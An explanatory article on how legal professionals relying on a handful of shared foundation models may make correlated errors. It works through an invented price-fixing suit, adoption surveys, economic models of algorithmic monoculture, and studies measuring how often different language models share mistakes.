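# Correlated errors when a whole profession reasons through one foundation model

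## What does it mean for a profession to reason through one model?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which companies use to build many products for different users. When most members of a profession research and draft with products built on the same few foundation models, they may cite the same sources, make the same arguments, and get the same things wrong at the same time. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. Law is the best profession in which to observe this, because lawyers argue in writing, courts keep what they file, and scholars have studied legal research tools for decades.

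In an invented lawsuit, a group of shops sues several manufacturers for fixing prices. The manufacturers reply that the shops passed the higher prices on to their customers, and that the amount passed on varies so much between shops that no judge should let one suit go forward on behalf of them all. The shops' lawyer asks CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, whether this "pass-through" defence can block a class action in the federal court for Northern California. The manufacturers' lawyer asks the same question of Harvey, an AI product from the company of the same name. Some weeks later the judge's clerk, a lawyer who does research for the judge, checks the point in Lexis+ with Protégé, from the legal publisher LexisNexis. All three products use a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do the reading and writing. All three answers rely on the same four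 decisions, and all three overstate what one of those decisions held. Because the two lawyers disagree about nearly everything else, the clerk takes their agreement on that decision as a sign that they have read it correctly.

The lawsuit is fictional, but all three companies did offer Claude models in 2026.

### Why separate people search separately

In common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, much of the law comes from judges' earlier decisions. A decision that guides later courts is called a precedent. Courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them, but they can choose whether to follow decisions from elsewhere. An authority is any source, such as a case or statute, that a lawyer or judge cites for a statement of law. Each side submits its authorities and reasoning to the court in a written argument called a brief, and the judge works largely from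 the briefs.

Nobody can read every decision that might matter. A search finds only some of them, and which ones it finds depends on the searcher's choice of words, habits and hunches. Courts cope by relying on several people who search for different reasons. The shops' lawyer wants decisions that help the shops, the manufacturers' lawyer wants the ones that the shops' lawyer missed or hoped nobody would find, and the clerk has no side. If one of them misreads a case, another has both a motive and a chance to notice. This works even if none of them is unusually careful, as long as they don't all miss the same thing.

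Lawyers also sell this difference. Everhard and Nuara (2026) argue in *The legal profession’s monoculture trap in the AI age* that in an adversarial system the value of advice depends partly on how it differs from what opposing counsel produces. They founded a firm that charges for senior lawyers' judgment, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and they support it with anecdotes. Their argument is sound but limited. It is harder to determine how much difference AI tools remove, because lawyers' research was never completely independent. Most of them had already been using the same two databases for years.

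### The layers of a legal AI product

Rival products can share some of their parts while differing in the rest, so it helps to take one apart.

The bottom layer of a legal AI product is a foundation model, which takes in text and produces text using patterns from an enormous body of writing, including a good deal of law. It supplies most of what looks like reasoning in an answer, such as which issue comes first, how broadly to read a case and how confident to sound. Legal AI companies mostly pay other companies for access to these models. In May 2026, Harvey's help page listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its main rivals use the same suppliers.

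Some companies then train a base model further on legal material. Thomson Reuters did this to build Thomson, which it launched in August 2026. It started with an open-weight model, one that outsiders can download and alter. According to *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026), the company trained that model on its own content, then had legal professionals guide a second round of training. It also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to work with the company's research services. The project cost about $40 million over two years, though the final training run cost only about $450,000.

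Training of this kind sets a product apart from its rivals, although its base model may be available to them too. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* lists two open-weight Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the starting point. In an August 2026 article, Thomson Reuters (2026) says that the base is Snowdon, a model from Imperial College London, and that the company has changed the base many times. 晨阳 (2026) reports in *估值超700亿的OpenAI“亲儿子”叛变* that Harvey has also built its own model, Tenet, on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

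The next layer is the document collection. CoCounsel searches Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database of cases and commentary. Protégé can combine LexisNexis' competing database with the open web and the user's own files, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025). Court decisions are public, so the two databases overlap heavily in cases and differ mainly in what their editors add. One company's collection can also appear in another company's product. A June 2025 alliance brought LexisNexis content into Harvey, according to Sacra's investor research report *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*. The manufacturers' lawyer and the clerk in the invented lawsuit might therefore share a collection as well as a model.

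Retrieval is the step in which a tool searches the collection and passes some of the documents to the model. Each company builds its own search, so two products built on one model can give it different cases. But the search is not fully separate from the model, because a model often plans it. In Harvey's example, which uses the question about the pass-through defence, a planning model breaks the question into sub-questions and lists case searches for each, with examples of what to look for. Other parts of the system run the searches and summarise the cases, and the planning model combines the results. If two products break up a question in the same way, their searches start from the same sub-questions, even if they use different databases. Retrieval also has to supply recent law. Harvey says the model's own knowledge in its automatic mode ends in June 2024, so a later decision enters an answer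 only if the search finds it or the user supplies it.

The company wraps all this in instructions, which include hidden text and rules about what to search, what order to work in and how to check citations. Vendors do much of their own engineering here. Thomson Reuters said that Anthropic's kit for building agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves) provides a framework, and that Thomson Reuters adds the orchestration, legal content, verification and workflow controls (statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters, Anthropic + A Surprise Video*, 2026).

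The interface determines how much of a lawyer's thinking passes through the model. A search box that returns a list of cases leaves the argument to the lawyer, whereas Westlaw Brief Builder, which Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in August, proposes the facts, arguments and supporting authority for a first draft. The interface also sets defaults. In Harvey, the software chooses the model unless someone steps in. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) points out that firms can switch off a supplier and individual users can pick a model, but Harvey tells its customers that for most users the choice happens behind the scenes.

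### How widely lawyers and judges use these tools

In the broadest survey of firms, the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) questioned more than 500 of its member firms in 2026, which have 140,000 lawyers between them. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, reports that 94% of the firms were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. Legal research and first drafts were among the most common uses, each at 73% to 79%.

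Best Lawyers, a company that ranks lawyers and firms, used a stricter test than "using or exploring" and got a much lower number. In its November 2026 report, 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% the year before (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

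Most figures on individual lawyers' use of AI come from vendors. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* surveyed 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in mid-2026 and put adoption at 94%. According to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026), about a third use AI every day and another third several times a week. In the United States, Everlaw, which sells software for handling evidence, and the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 300 in-house lawyers and other legal staff. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* found that 86% used generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025. These numbers may be too high, because both sponsors sell AI to the people they surveyed and people who use AI are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

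Judges are further behind. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* and received 112 replies. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, with 30.0% of judges using AI for it themselves and 39.8% reporting that others in their chambers did. The second figure is probably too low, since several judges said they did not know what their staff used. The clerk in the invented lawsuit therefore has many real counterparts, though they were still a minority in late 2025.

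The judges also used different AI tools from the large firms. They most often named Westlaw's AI research (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). Only one of the 112 judges had used Claude at work, and none had used Harvey. However, about a fifth had used CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt around Claude, so a judge can now use a Claude model without ever having opened Claude itself.

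### How near the profession is to one model

The table lists the main products with the models that their makers or the trade press have named. The last column gives the share of firms in the ILTA survey that use or are exploring each product.

| Product | Foundation models | Legal documents | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | Claude; Thomson for bulk document review; other outside models | Westlaw, Practical Law | 44% |
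| Claude | Claude | The user's files, the web, and CoCounsel through a connection | 44% |
| Harvey | Claude, GPT and Gemini models; its own Tenet | LexisNexis content, the customer's files | 43% |
| Lexis+ with Protégé | Claude, GPT and Gemini models in its "General AI" part | LexisNexis, the web, the user's files | 26% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | GPT models | The user's files, the web | 22% |

In a March announcement by Thomson Reuters (2026), its head of technology, Joel Hron, described Claude's part in CoCounsel as "advanced reasoning capability at the foundation layer". The entry for Protégé is based on LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+® with Protégé*, which names the company's suppliers for brainstorming and general drafting and directs lawyers who need authoritative research to a separate "Legal AI" mode. The most common tool, at 76% of firms, is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office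 assistant that Microsoft first built on OpenAI's models.

On this evidence, the profession reasons through a small pool of models rather than one, and almost every product relies on the same three American suppliers. Among firms with 700 or more lawyers, the ILTA shares for Copilot, Harvey, Claude, Legora (a Swedish rival to Harvey) and CoCounsel add up to 326%, so the average firm of this size uses or is exploring more than three of the five.

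Thomson and Tenet add variety among the underlying models, while the model suppliers have begun to sell directly to lawyers. OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 set up for legal research, in September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). By November every business on ChatGPT Enterprise could request access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026). Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins think it plausible that two or three platforms will share the top of the legal market (*Harvey's strategic evolution*, Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession).

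Measuring how concentrated legal work is among models requires knowing what share of legal questions each model answers. That share can't be worked out by counting products, and the companies do not publish it. Harvey cannot yet show its users which model handled a given query.

"One model" can describe three situations, and errors spread differently in each. First, rival products may call the same model. If Claude misreads a decision, the misreading can appear in both CoCounsel and Harvey. Second, a profession may depend on one vendor that uses many models. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) cites Harvey's cofounder as saying that the company serves more than 3,000 customers. A flaw in Harvey's search or default instructions could reach many of them, whichever model produced the answer. Third, lawyers may use different models from different vendors that behave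 alike, perhaps because the models learned from much the same text. Experiments have found that rival models tend to err together. A firm that switches to another supplier's model escapes the first problem but may still have the third.

### Four things that can converge

Errors are correlated when people or models get the same questions wrong more often than they would if each erred independently. Suppose the two lawyers and the clerk each get one question in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same question one time in a thousand. If they all copy a single source without checking it, all three will miss the same question one time in ten. Real groups fall between these two cases, even without AI, because some questions are hard for everybody.

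Homogenization, a broader concept than correlated error, is a fall in the variety of work across a group, whether or not the work is wrong. One can occur without the other, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of convergence.

Sources converge when lawyers cite the same authorities. This is often appropriate, because if a higher court has decided the exact point, both briefs should cite its decision. Their agreement is then no evidence that the lawyers used the same tool. Convergence is a concern for optional citations, where a dozen decisions would support the point and every lawyer picks the same four.

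Lawyers can reach similar arguments from different sources, and opposing lawyers routinely read the same case in opposite ways. In the invented lawsuit, the two sides might disagree throughout their briefs, yet both treat the pass-through question as all or nothing and never consider dividing the shops into smaller groups with similar pricing.

Shared wording is the easiest kind of similarity to see and, in a brief, probably the least important. It matters more in contracts, because courts interpret the words on the page. Everhard and Nuara predict, without giving measurements, that generic clauses will replace unusual, negotiated ones as models learn from contracts that earlier models drafted.

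The other three may or may not bring mistakes with them. The best-known mistake is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case or other source that does not exist. It is also the easiest for software to catch, and LexisNexis, for one, automatically checks whether a cited source is real. An overstated holding is harder to catch because someone has to read the case. An omission is harder still. If all three searches miss the one decision that would have changed the outcome, nothing in either brief or in the clerk's memo shows that it is missing.

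## Why can one shared mistake cost more than many separate ones?

Suppose a hundred lawyers each advise a client on the same point of law, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If they work independently, about ten will be wrong. If they all take the answer from one tool that is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all hundred are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. The expected number of errors is still ten, and each client's risk is still 10%.

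The number of errors varies far more when the lawyers share one answer. For independent lawyers, the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the count will nearly always fall between 1 and 19. For lawyers who share one answer, the variance is 100² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900 and the standard deviation is 30. Sharing an answer raises the chance that all hundred are wrong from practically zero (0.1 to the power of 100) to 10%, and the chance that nobody is wrong from about 1 in 38,000 to 90%.

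Whether lawyers' errors are correlated makes no difference to a client who only wants sound advice. It matters when one lawyer's right answer can correct another's wrong one, as in court. Suppose the hundred lawyers, each wrong 10% of the time, face each other in fifty disputes. If they work independently, both sides are wrong in 1% of disputes, or half a dispute on average. In another nine disputes, exactly one lawyer is wrong, and the opponent has every reason to tell the judge. If they share the tool, both sides are wrong in 10% of disputes, or five on average. The average number of mistakes is the same, but in ten times as many disputes neither lawyer can catch the mistake.

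A shared tool could make up for correlated errors by being more accurate. If two lawyers work independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on the same question 1% of the time. A tool they both relied on would have to be wrong at most 1% of the time to match that. Even a very good tool that halved each lawyer's error rate would still be wrong 5% of the time.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

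The effective number of opinions shows where a group stands between full independence and perfect copying. It is the number of fully independent judgments that would be as informative as the group's correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the size of the group and r is the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey statistics.

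*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this derivation for votes among an AI model's answers, and the same steps apply to lawyers. Each of n lawyers scores 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p is the chance of an error, and r is the correlation between any two lawyers' errors. The variance of the group's average score is the sum of n variances, each p(1 − p), and n(n − 1) covariances, each r × p(1 − p), all divided by n². This simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average score of m independent lawyers has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

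For the hundred lawyers, each with a 10% chance of error, it works out as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of opinions | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Chance that two opposing lawyers are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 10% |

Most of the loss occurs at low correlations. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, already reduces a hundred opinions to the equivalent of about nine independent ones. Adding people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand lawyers are worth no more than 1.7 independent opinions. The same limit applies to rival AI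 models, and Kohli found that nine of them were worth about two independent votes.

The formula assumes that every pair of lawyers is about equally correlated, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it describes the variance of raw errors directly only if everyone's errors have the same variance. It also doesn't determine how often everyone is wrong at once. Suppose that all hundred lawyers copy one answer on 60% of legal points and work independently on the rest. The correlation is 0.6, and all hundred are wrong about 6% of the time. Now suppose that they always work independently, but some points are much harder than others. If difficulty follows a beta distribution that again gives a correlation of 0.6, all hundred are wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Estimating the risk of a profession-wide mistake therefore requires knowing why the errors are correlated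 as well as how strongly. It is difficult to separate the effect of hard questions from that of shared habits, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the measured correlation depends on the baseline an analyst picks.

Models can share a mistake because of a gap in their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers several models that each have a chance q of misjudging a particular case. If k models learn from separate data, the chance that they all misjudge it is q to the power of k. If they learn from the same data and it contains no example of that kind of case, they can all misjudge it, even though each is accurate overall. Retraining on the same data can fix an error that came from chance in the training process, but it can't supply the missing example. In law, the equivalent would be an unusual point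 on which little has been written, and clients most need a second opinion on such points.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

A shared tool can do harm even when it is better than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this with an influential hiring model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm. Both methods make random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The human evaluators make their mistakes independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

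The firm that picks first always does better with the more accurate ranking. If the second firm uses the same algorithm as the first, it gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. If it uses its own evaluator instead, the two rankings will often differ on who is best, and then it gets its own top-ranked candidate. So an independent ranking has value beyond its accuracy.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. Rankings of the candidates follow the Mallows model, where each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for human evaluators and 2.17 for an algorithm. Humans then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. If both firms use humans, each hires someone worth 2.241 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, it gets 2.276 and its rival gets 2.229. The rival can do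 better by switching too, and then both get 2.235. Each switch helps the firm that makes it, but both firms end up slightly worse off than when they both used humans.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this happens under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list, which makes an independent ranking worth having. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

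Gradually improving the algorithm shows why these conditions are enough. When it is only as accurate as a human, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own human evaluator. At some higher accuracy, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm that uses a human while its rival uses the algorithm does worse than a firm whose rival also uses a human. So at that accuracy, two firms using the algorithm do worse than two firms using human evaluators. If the algorithm then gets very slightly better, both firms strictly prefer it but still do worse than if both used humans.

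Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if the evaluators' errors follow a normal or a Laplace distribution. With Laplace errors and fifteen candidates, the first condition can fail, and a firm may do better by copying its rival. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

Even where the conditions hold, the algorithm's advantage over the humans must fall within a narrow range. In the three-candidate case, it has to put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, both firms gain by sharing it. The losses in the paper's examples are also small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss in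 a more general version of the model. If every candidate has non-negative value and rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates, the best achievable total is at most twice what self-interested firms reach. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that firms can also do much better if they stop following the shared ranking mechanically. The result is best read as a proof that better tools can make a group's decisions worse, and it gives little reason to expect that they usually will.

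### Who gets shut out

A total can also hide who the mistakes harm, and philosophers have worried more about those people. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider an employer who will only interview people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this silly rule does not wrong the people it excludes, since an employer has no general duty to be sensible and the applicants can try elsewhere. If every employer uses the same rule, applicants without purple shoelaces have nowhere else to try. Creel and Hellman think the wrong lies in excluding people from such a large part of life, which needs a justification that a silly rule cannot provide. Having several vendors may not prevent this exclusion, because algorithms trained on the same data can reject the same people. For example, medical AI developers have drawn patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts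 and New York.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, complicate this with a model of many firms and a fixed number of jobs. Each firm estimates every applicant's value with some error. The firms either share one estimate (monoculture) or make their own, and applicants take the offer they like best. Because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one in both cases. With a shared estimate, anyone who gets one offer gets them all, so everyone who finds a job gets their favourite. On average, applicants are better off under monoculture. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications.

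Firms hire worse applicants under monoculture, when they all rely on one shared estimate of each applicant, than when they judge independently. Many firms judging independently hire almost exactly the best applicants, although no firm can identify those people by itself. An applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough, and the highest of many estimates is a good guide to true value if extreme errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, some strong applicants get no job because the shared estimate undervalues them.

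In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the exclusion objection more generally because the number of jobs is fixed. They argue that if a shared algorithm turns one person away, someone else gets the job. They accept that independent algorithms would let more people through if every firm hired anyone above a set score, but reply that this assumes there are more jobs.

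That reply is convincing for hiring but much weaker for legal advice, because there is no fixed number of claims that lawyers will find sound. Lawyers' time is limited, but turning away a client with a good but unusual claim does not make another client's claim any better. The client can keep asking lawyers until one agrees that the claim is good, and each independent lawyer gives them another chance. If the lawyers all put the question to tools with the same blind spot, the client gets only one chance, however many lawyers they visit. So Creel and Hellman's worry applies better to law than to the jobs and loans they had in mind.

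### What each lawyer gains and the court loses

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not apply directly to law, because it depends on candidates running out, whereas any number of lawyers can cite the same case. But lawyers can run into a similar problem for a different reason.

The two opposing lawyers from the earlier example each have a 10% chance of error, and both can now use a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time. This example assumes that each relies entirely on either the tool or their own research, and that whoever is right can show the judge that the other is wrong.

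| Shops' lawyer | Manufacturers' lawyer | Only the shops' lawyer is wrong | Only the manufacturers' lawyer is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | Own research | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Tool | Own research | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Tool | Tool | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The shops' lawyer gains by adopting the tool first, because the opponent is then more likely to be embarrassed by a mistake. The manufacturers' lawyer then has a strong reason to adopt it too, since doing so removes a 9.5% risk of embarrassment and gives up only a 4.5% chance of embarrassing the other side. Once both have it, neither can be wrong alone. Their clients get better advice than when neither lawyer had the tool, but the judge is five times as likely to hear the same mistake from both sides. Most of that harm falls on the court and everyone who later relies on its ruling, and neither lawyer has to consider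 them. In this example, the court would be best off if only one side used the tool.

The numbers are invented and the assumptions extreme, since most lawyers will do some checking of their own. Still, the example shows how strong the incentive to check is. If both sides use the tool, a lawyer who repeats the research independently gains an edge only when the tool is wrong and the lawyer is right, which is 4.5% of the time. That may well be worth the hours in a large case. If the tool improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the edge falls to 0.9%, and fewer clients will pay for the extra research. Lawyers may therefore be least likely to look for the mistakes that remain in a good tool. But a lot of legal work, such as a will or a routine lease, never goes before an opponent or a judge, and there halving the error rate is mostly a gain.

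Competition could also lead lawyers to make more varied arguments. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models people who use the same generative tool and earn less when others produce the same thing. They can make the tool's answers more or less varied, but they can't change which answers it ranks highest. In the simplest example, two users choose between products worth 3 and 2, and they split the value if they pick the same one. Without competition, both would always pick the first. With it, each picks the first 80% of the time. Total value would be highest if each picked it 60% of the time, but they pick it more often because each ignores how much a duplicate reduces the other's earnings. Raghavan proves that, beyond this example, more competition produces more variety, though never more than would be best for everyone and usually less.

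Competition discourages similarity only when similarity hurts the user. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who generate problem sets, who aren't hurt because a good exercise is just as useful when another school uses it too. Similarity does hurt two lawyers on opposite sides of one lawsuit if the judge rewards the one who found something extra. Lawyers in unrelated lawsuits are like the teachers, because no client is worse off if a hundred briefs in a hundred cases rely on the same four decisions. Competition therefore works against convergence within a case but does very little about convergence across the profession.

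### How precedent keeps a mistake alive

A wrong answer can do more lasting damage in court than in most fields, because courts turn some answers into law. In the invented price-fixing suit, the judge might accept the overstated reading that both lawyers and the clerk took from their tools. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but they can read it, as can lawyers who later research the pass-through defence. Before the ruling, anyone who read the four original decisions carefully could have caught the overstatement. The ruling would add a fifth decision that does adopt the broad reading. A lawyer who cited it for that reading would be describing it accurately, so citation-checking software would find nothing wrong.

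If an appeal court then adopts the same reading, lower courts must follow it, and careful research then leads lawyers to the mistake. Removing it takes a higher court, a change of mind by the same court, or a new statute, and somebody has to pay for a case that raises the question again.

Precedent can also preserve a mistake that one lawyer makes without AI, but independent research offers some protection because it tends to produce courts that disagree. Suppose ten trial courts face the same question and each has a 10% chance of adopting the wrong reading. If they err independently, there is a 65% chance that they will split. A split shows later lawyers that the point is open and gives a higher court a reason to settle it. If all ten rely on the same answer, they never split, and a lawyer in the eleventh case can truthfully say that every court to consider the question has reached the same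 conclusion. At a correlation of 0.6, the ten rulings provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, but readers can't tell this from the rulings themselves. Even without AI, the ten would not be fully independent, because judges have always relied on each other's rulings.

One advantage of a shared mistake is that a single correction can fix it for everybody. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and remove if every decision comes from one algorithm. A legal publisher could correct its tool overnight for all its customers, but that would not reopen decided cases. The mistaken rulings would stay in the database, where the corrected tool would keep finding them. The timing of the correction therefore matters much more in law than in hiring. A correction made before the first ruling benefits everyone at once, but one made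 after an appeal court has ruled changes very little.

### Arguments that nobody tests

Convergence can do harm even if every brief is correct. When a lawyer makes a new argument, the court's response tells everyone else whether it works. If nobody makes the argument, the law stays uncertain on that point.

Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most compelling objection to monoculture, although they reject most of the others. They model it with a thousand people who choose, one after another, between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same few trial results and picks whichever option has the better record so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all the earlier results. In the alternative, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone in the single group may abandon it and never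 learn that it was better. With several groups, another group may keep using it long enough to find out. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better.

Everyone in this model chooses sensibly by their own standards, and the same is true of lawyers. Their duty is to their current client, so they should normally pick the argument most likely to succeed. Few clients would pay to test a doubtful theory for the benefit of future litigants.

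Hiring has a partial remedy, because firms cannot all employ the same person and some must try candidates they are less sure of. Law has less of this built-in exploration, because any number of lawyers can use the same argument. However, lawyers can learn from each other's results, since courts publish many of their decisions. Before AI, lawyers differed mainly in their starting hunches about which arguments were worth trying. In a second set of simulations, which models hiring, Hedden and Raghavan let all firms see each other's results and varied only the information they began with. Firms with independent starting information still learned more than firms with identical starting information. This gives some support to the argument about law, though neither set of simulations combines public results with arguments that everyone can use at once.

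Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a few people can explore enough for everyone if they have unusual preferences, ignore the recommendation or enjoy taking risks. A single tool that pooled all the information behind many independent ones could do as well or better, if anyone could build it. In law, some lawyers have to explore because the standard argument loses for them, whatever their tool suggests first. Campaign groups also bring some cases specifically to test a new theory.

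New arguments are therefore most likely to be missed where the standard ones are good enough for both sides. In the price-fixing suit, each lawyer had a respectable position on the pass-through defence, and neither needed to ask whether the shops could sue in smaller groups, each made up of shops with similar pricing. The judge might have rejected the idea, but the next set of shops will have no ruling on it to work from.

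## How often do different models make the same mistake?

A lawyer who doubts CoCounsel's answer can try the same question on a product that runs on another company's model. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less the second answer helps. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from multiple-choice tests, which make it easy to see when two models have given the same wrong answer.

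### When both models are wrong

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used two public leaderboards on which many models answer the same exam questions in dozens of subjects, including computer science, history and jurisprudence. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that both got right, because two good models agree most of the time by being right.

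| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Same wrong answer if both guess at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column differs because HELM questions have three wrong answers, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, matched more often than they would have by random guessing. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

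When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, coming from the same company raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The team's regression puts this at about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The same increase in accuracy on Hugging Face takes the rate from 40% to 45%. Law firms naturally want the best model from each supplier, but on the HELM figures, using two suppliers instead of one lowers the rate by about 2 points, while choosing models one standard deviation above average accuracy raises it by about 14.

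Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that their model rates highest. When each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of this gap is to be expected, since some applicants were unsuitable and good employers should agree about them. Still, the result supports Creel and Hellman's worry that a market with many different algorithms may give a rejected person few second chances.

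Most of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared error using a different measure, CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

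CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often. If the models' accuracies are a and b, independent models both pick the right answer with probability ab. On a question with k options, they pick the same wrong answer with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

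CAPA can also account for the models' confidence. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. Two models with different top answers then count as very similar if each prefers its answer by only 51 to 49.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other companies in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, and on one of them it rose in all 14 subjects, including law. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they counted the questions that only one model got wrong, so the finding doesn't depend on excluding them.

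They also had models mark each other's answers. Models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found much the same thing. This happens because a marker that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. A law firm that uses one model to check another's research can therefore miss the mistakes both models make.

### Hard questions and look-alike models

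Both teams assume that an independent model would be equally likely to get any question wrong, and equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. Jo and colleagues show how much the results depend on this assumption.

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two models with nothing in common each get 5% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones wrong, or 20% overall. An analyst who knows only their accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 4 of the 100 questions (20% of 20%). Both will actually be wrong on about 13, nearly all of them hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.56, entirely because some questions are harder than others.

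Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose every four-option question has one especially plausible wrong answer, which models choose three-quarters of the time when they are wrong. Two independent models that are both wrong will then give the same answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate on HELM.

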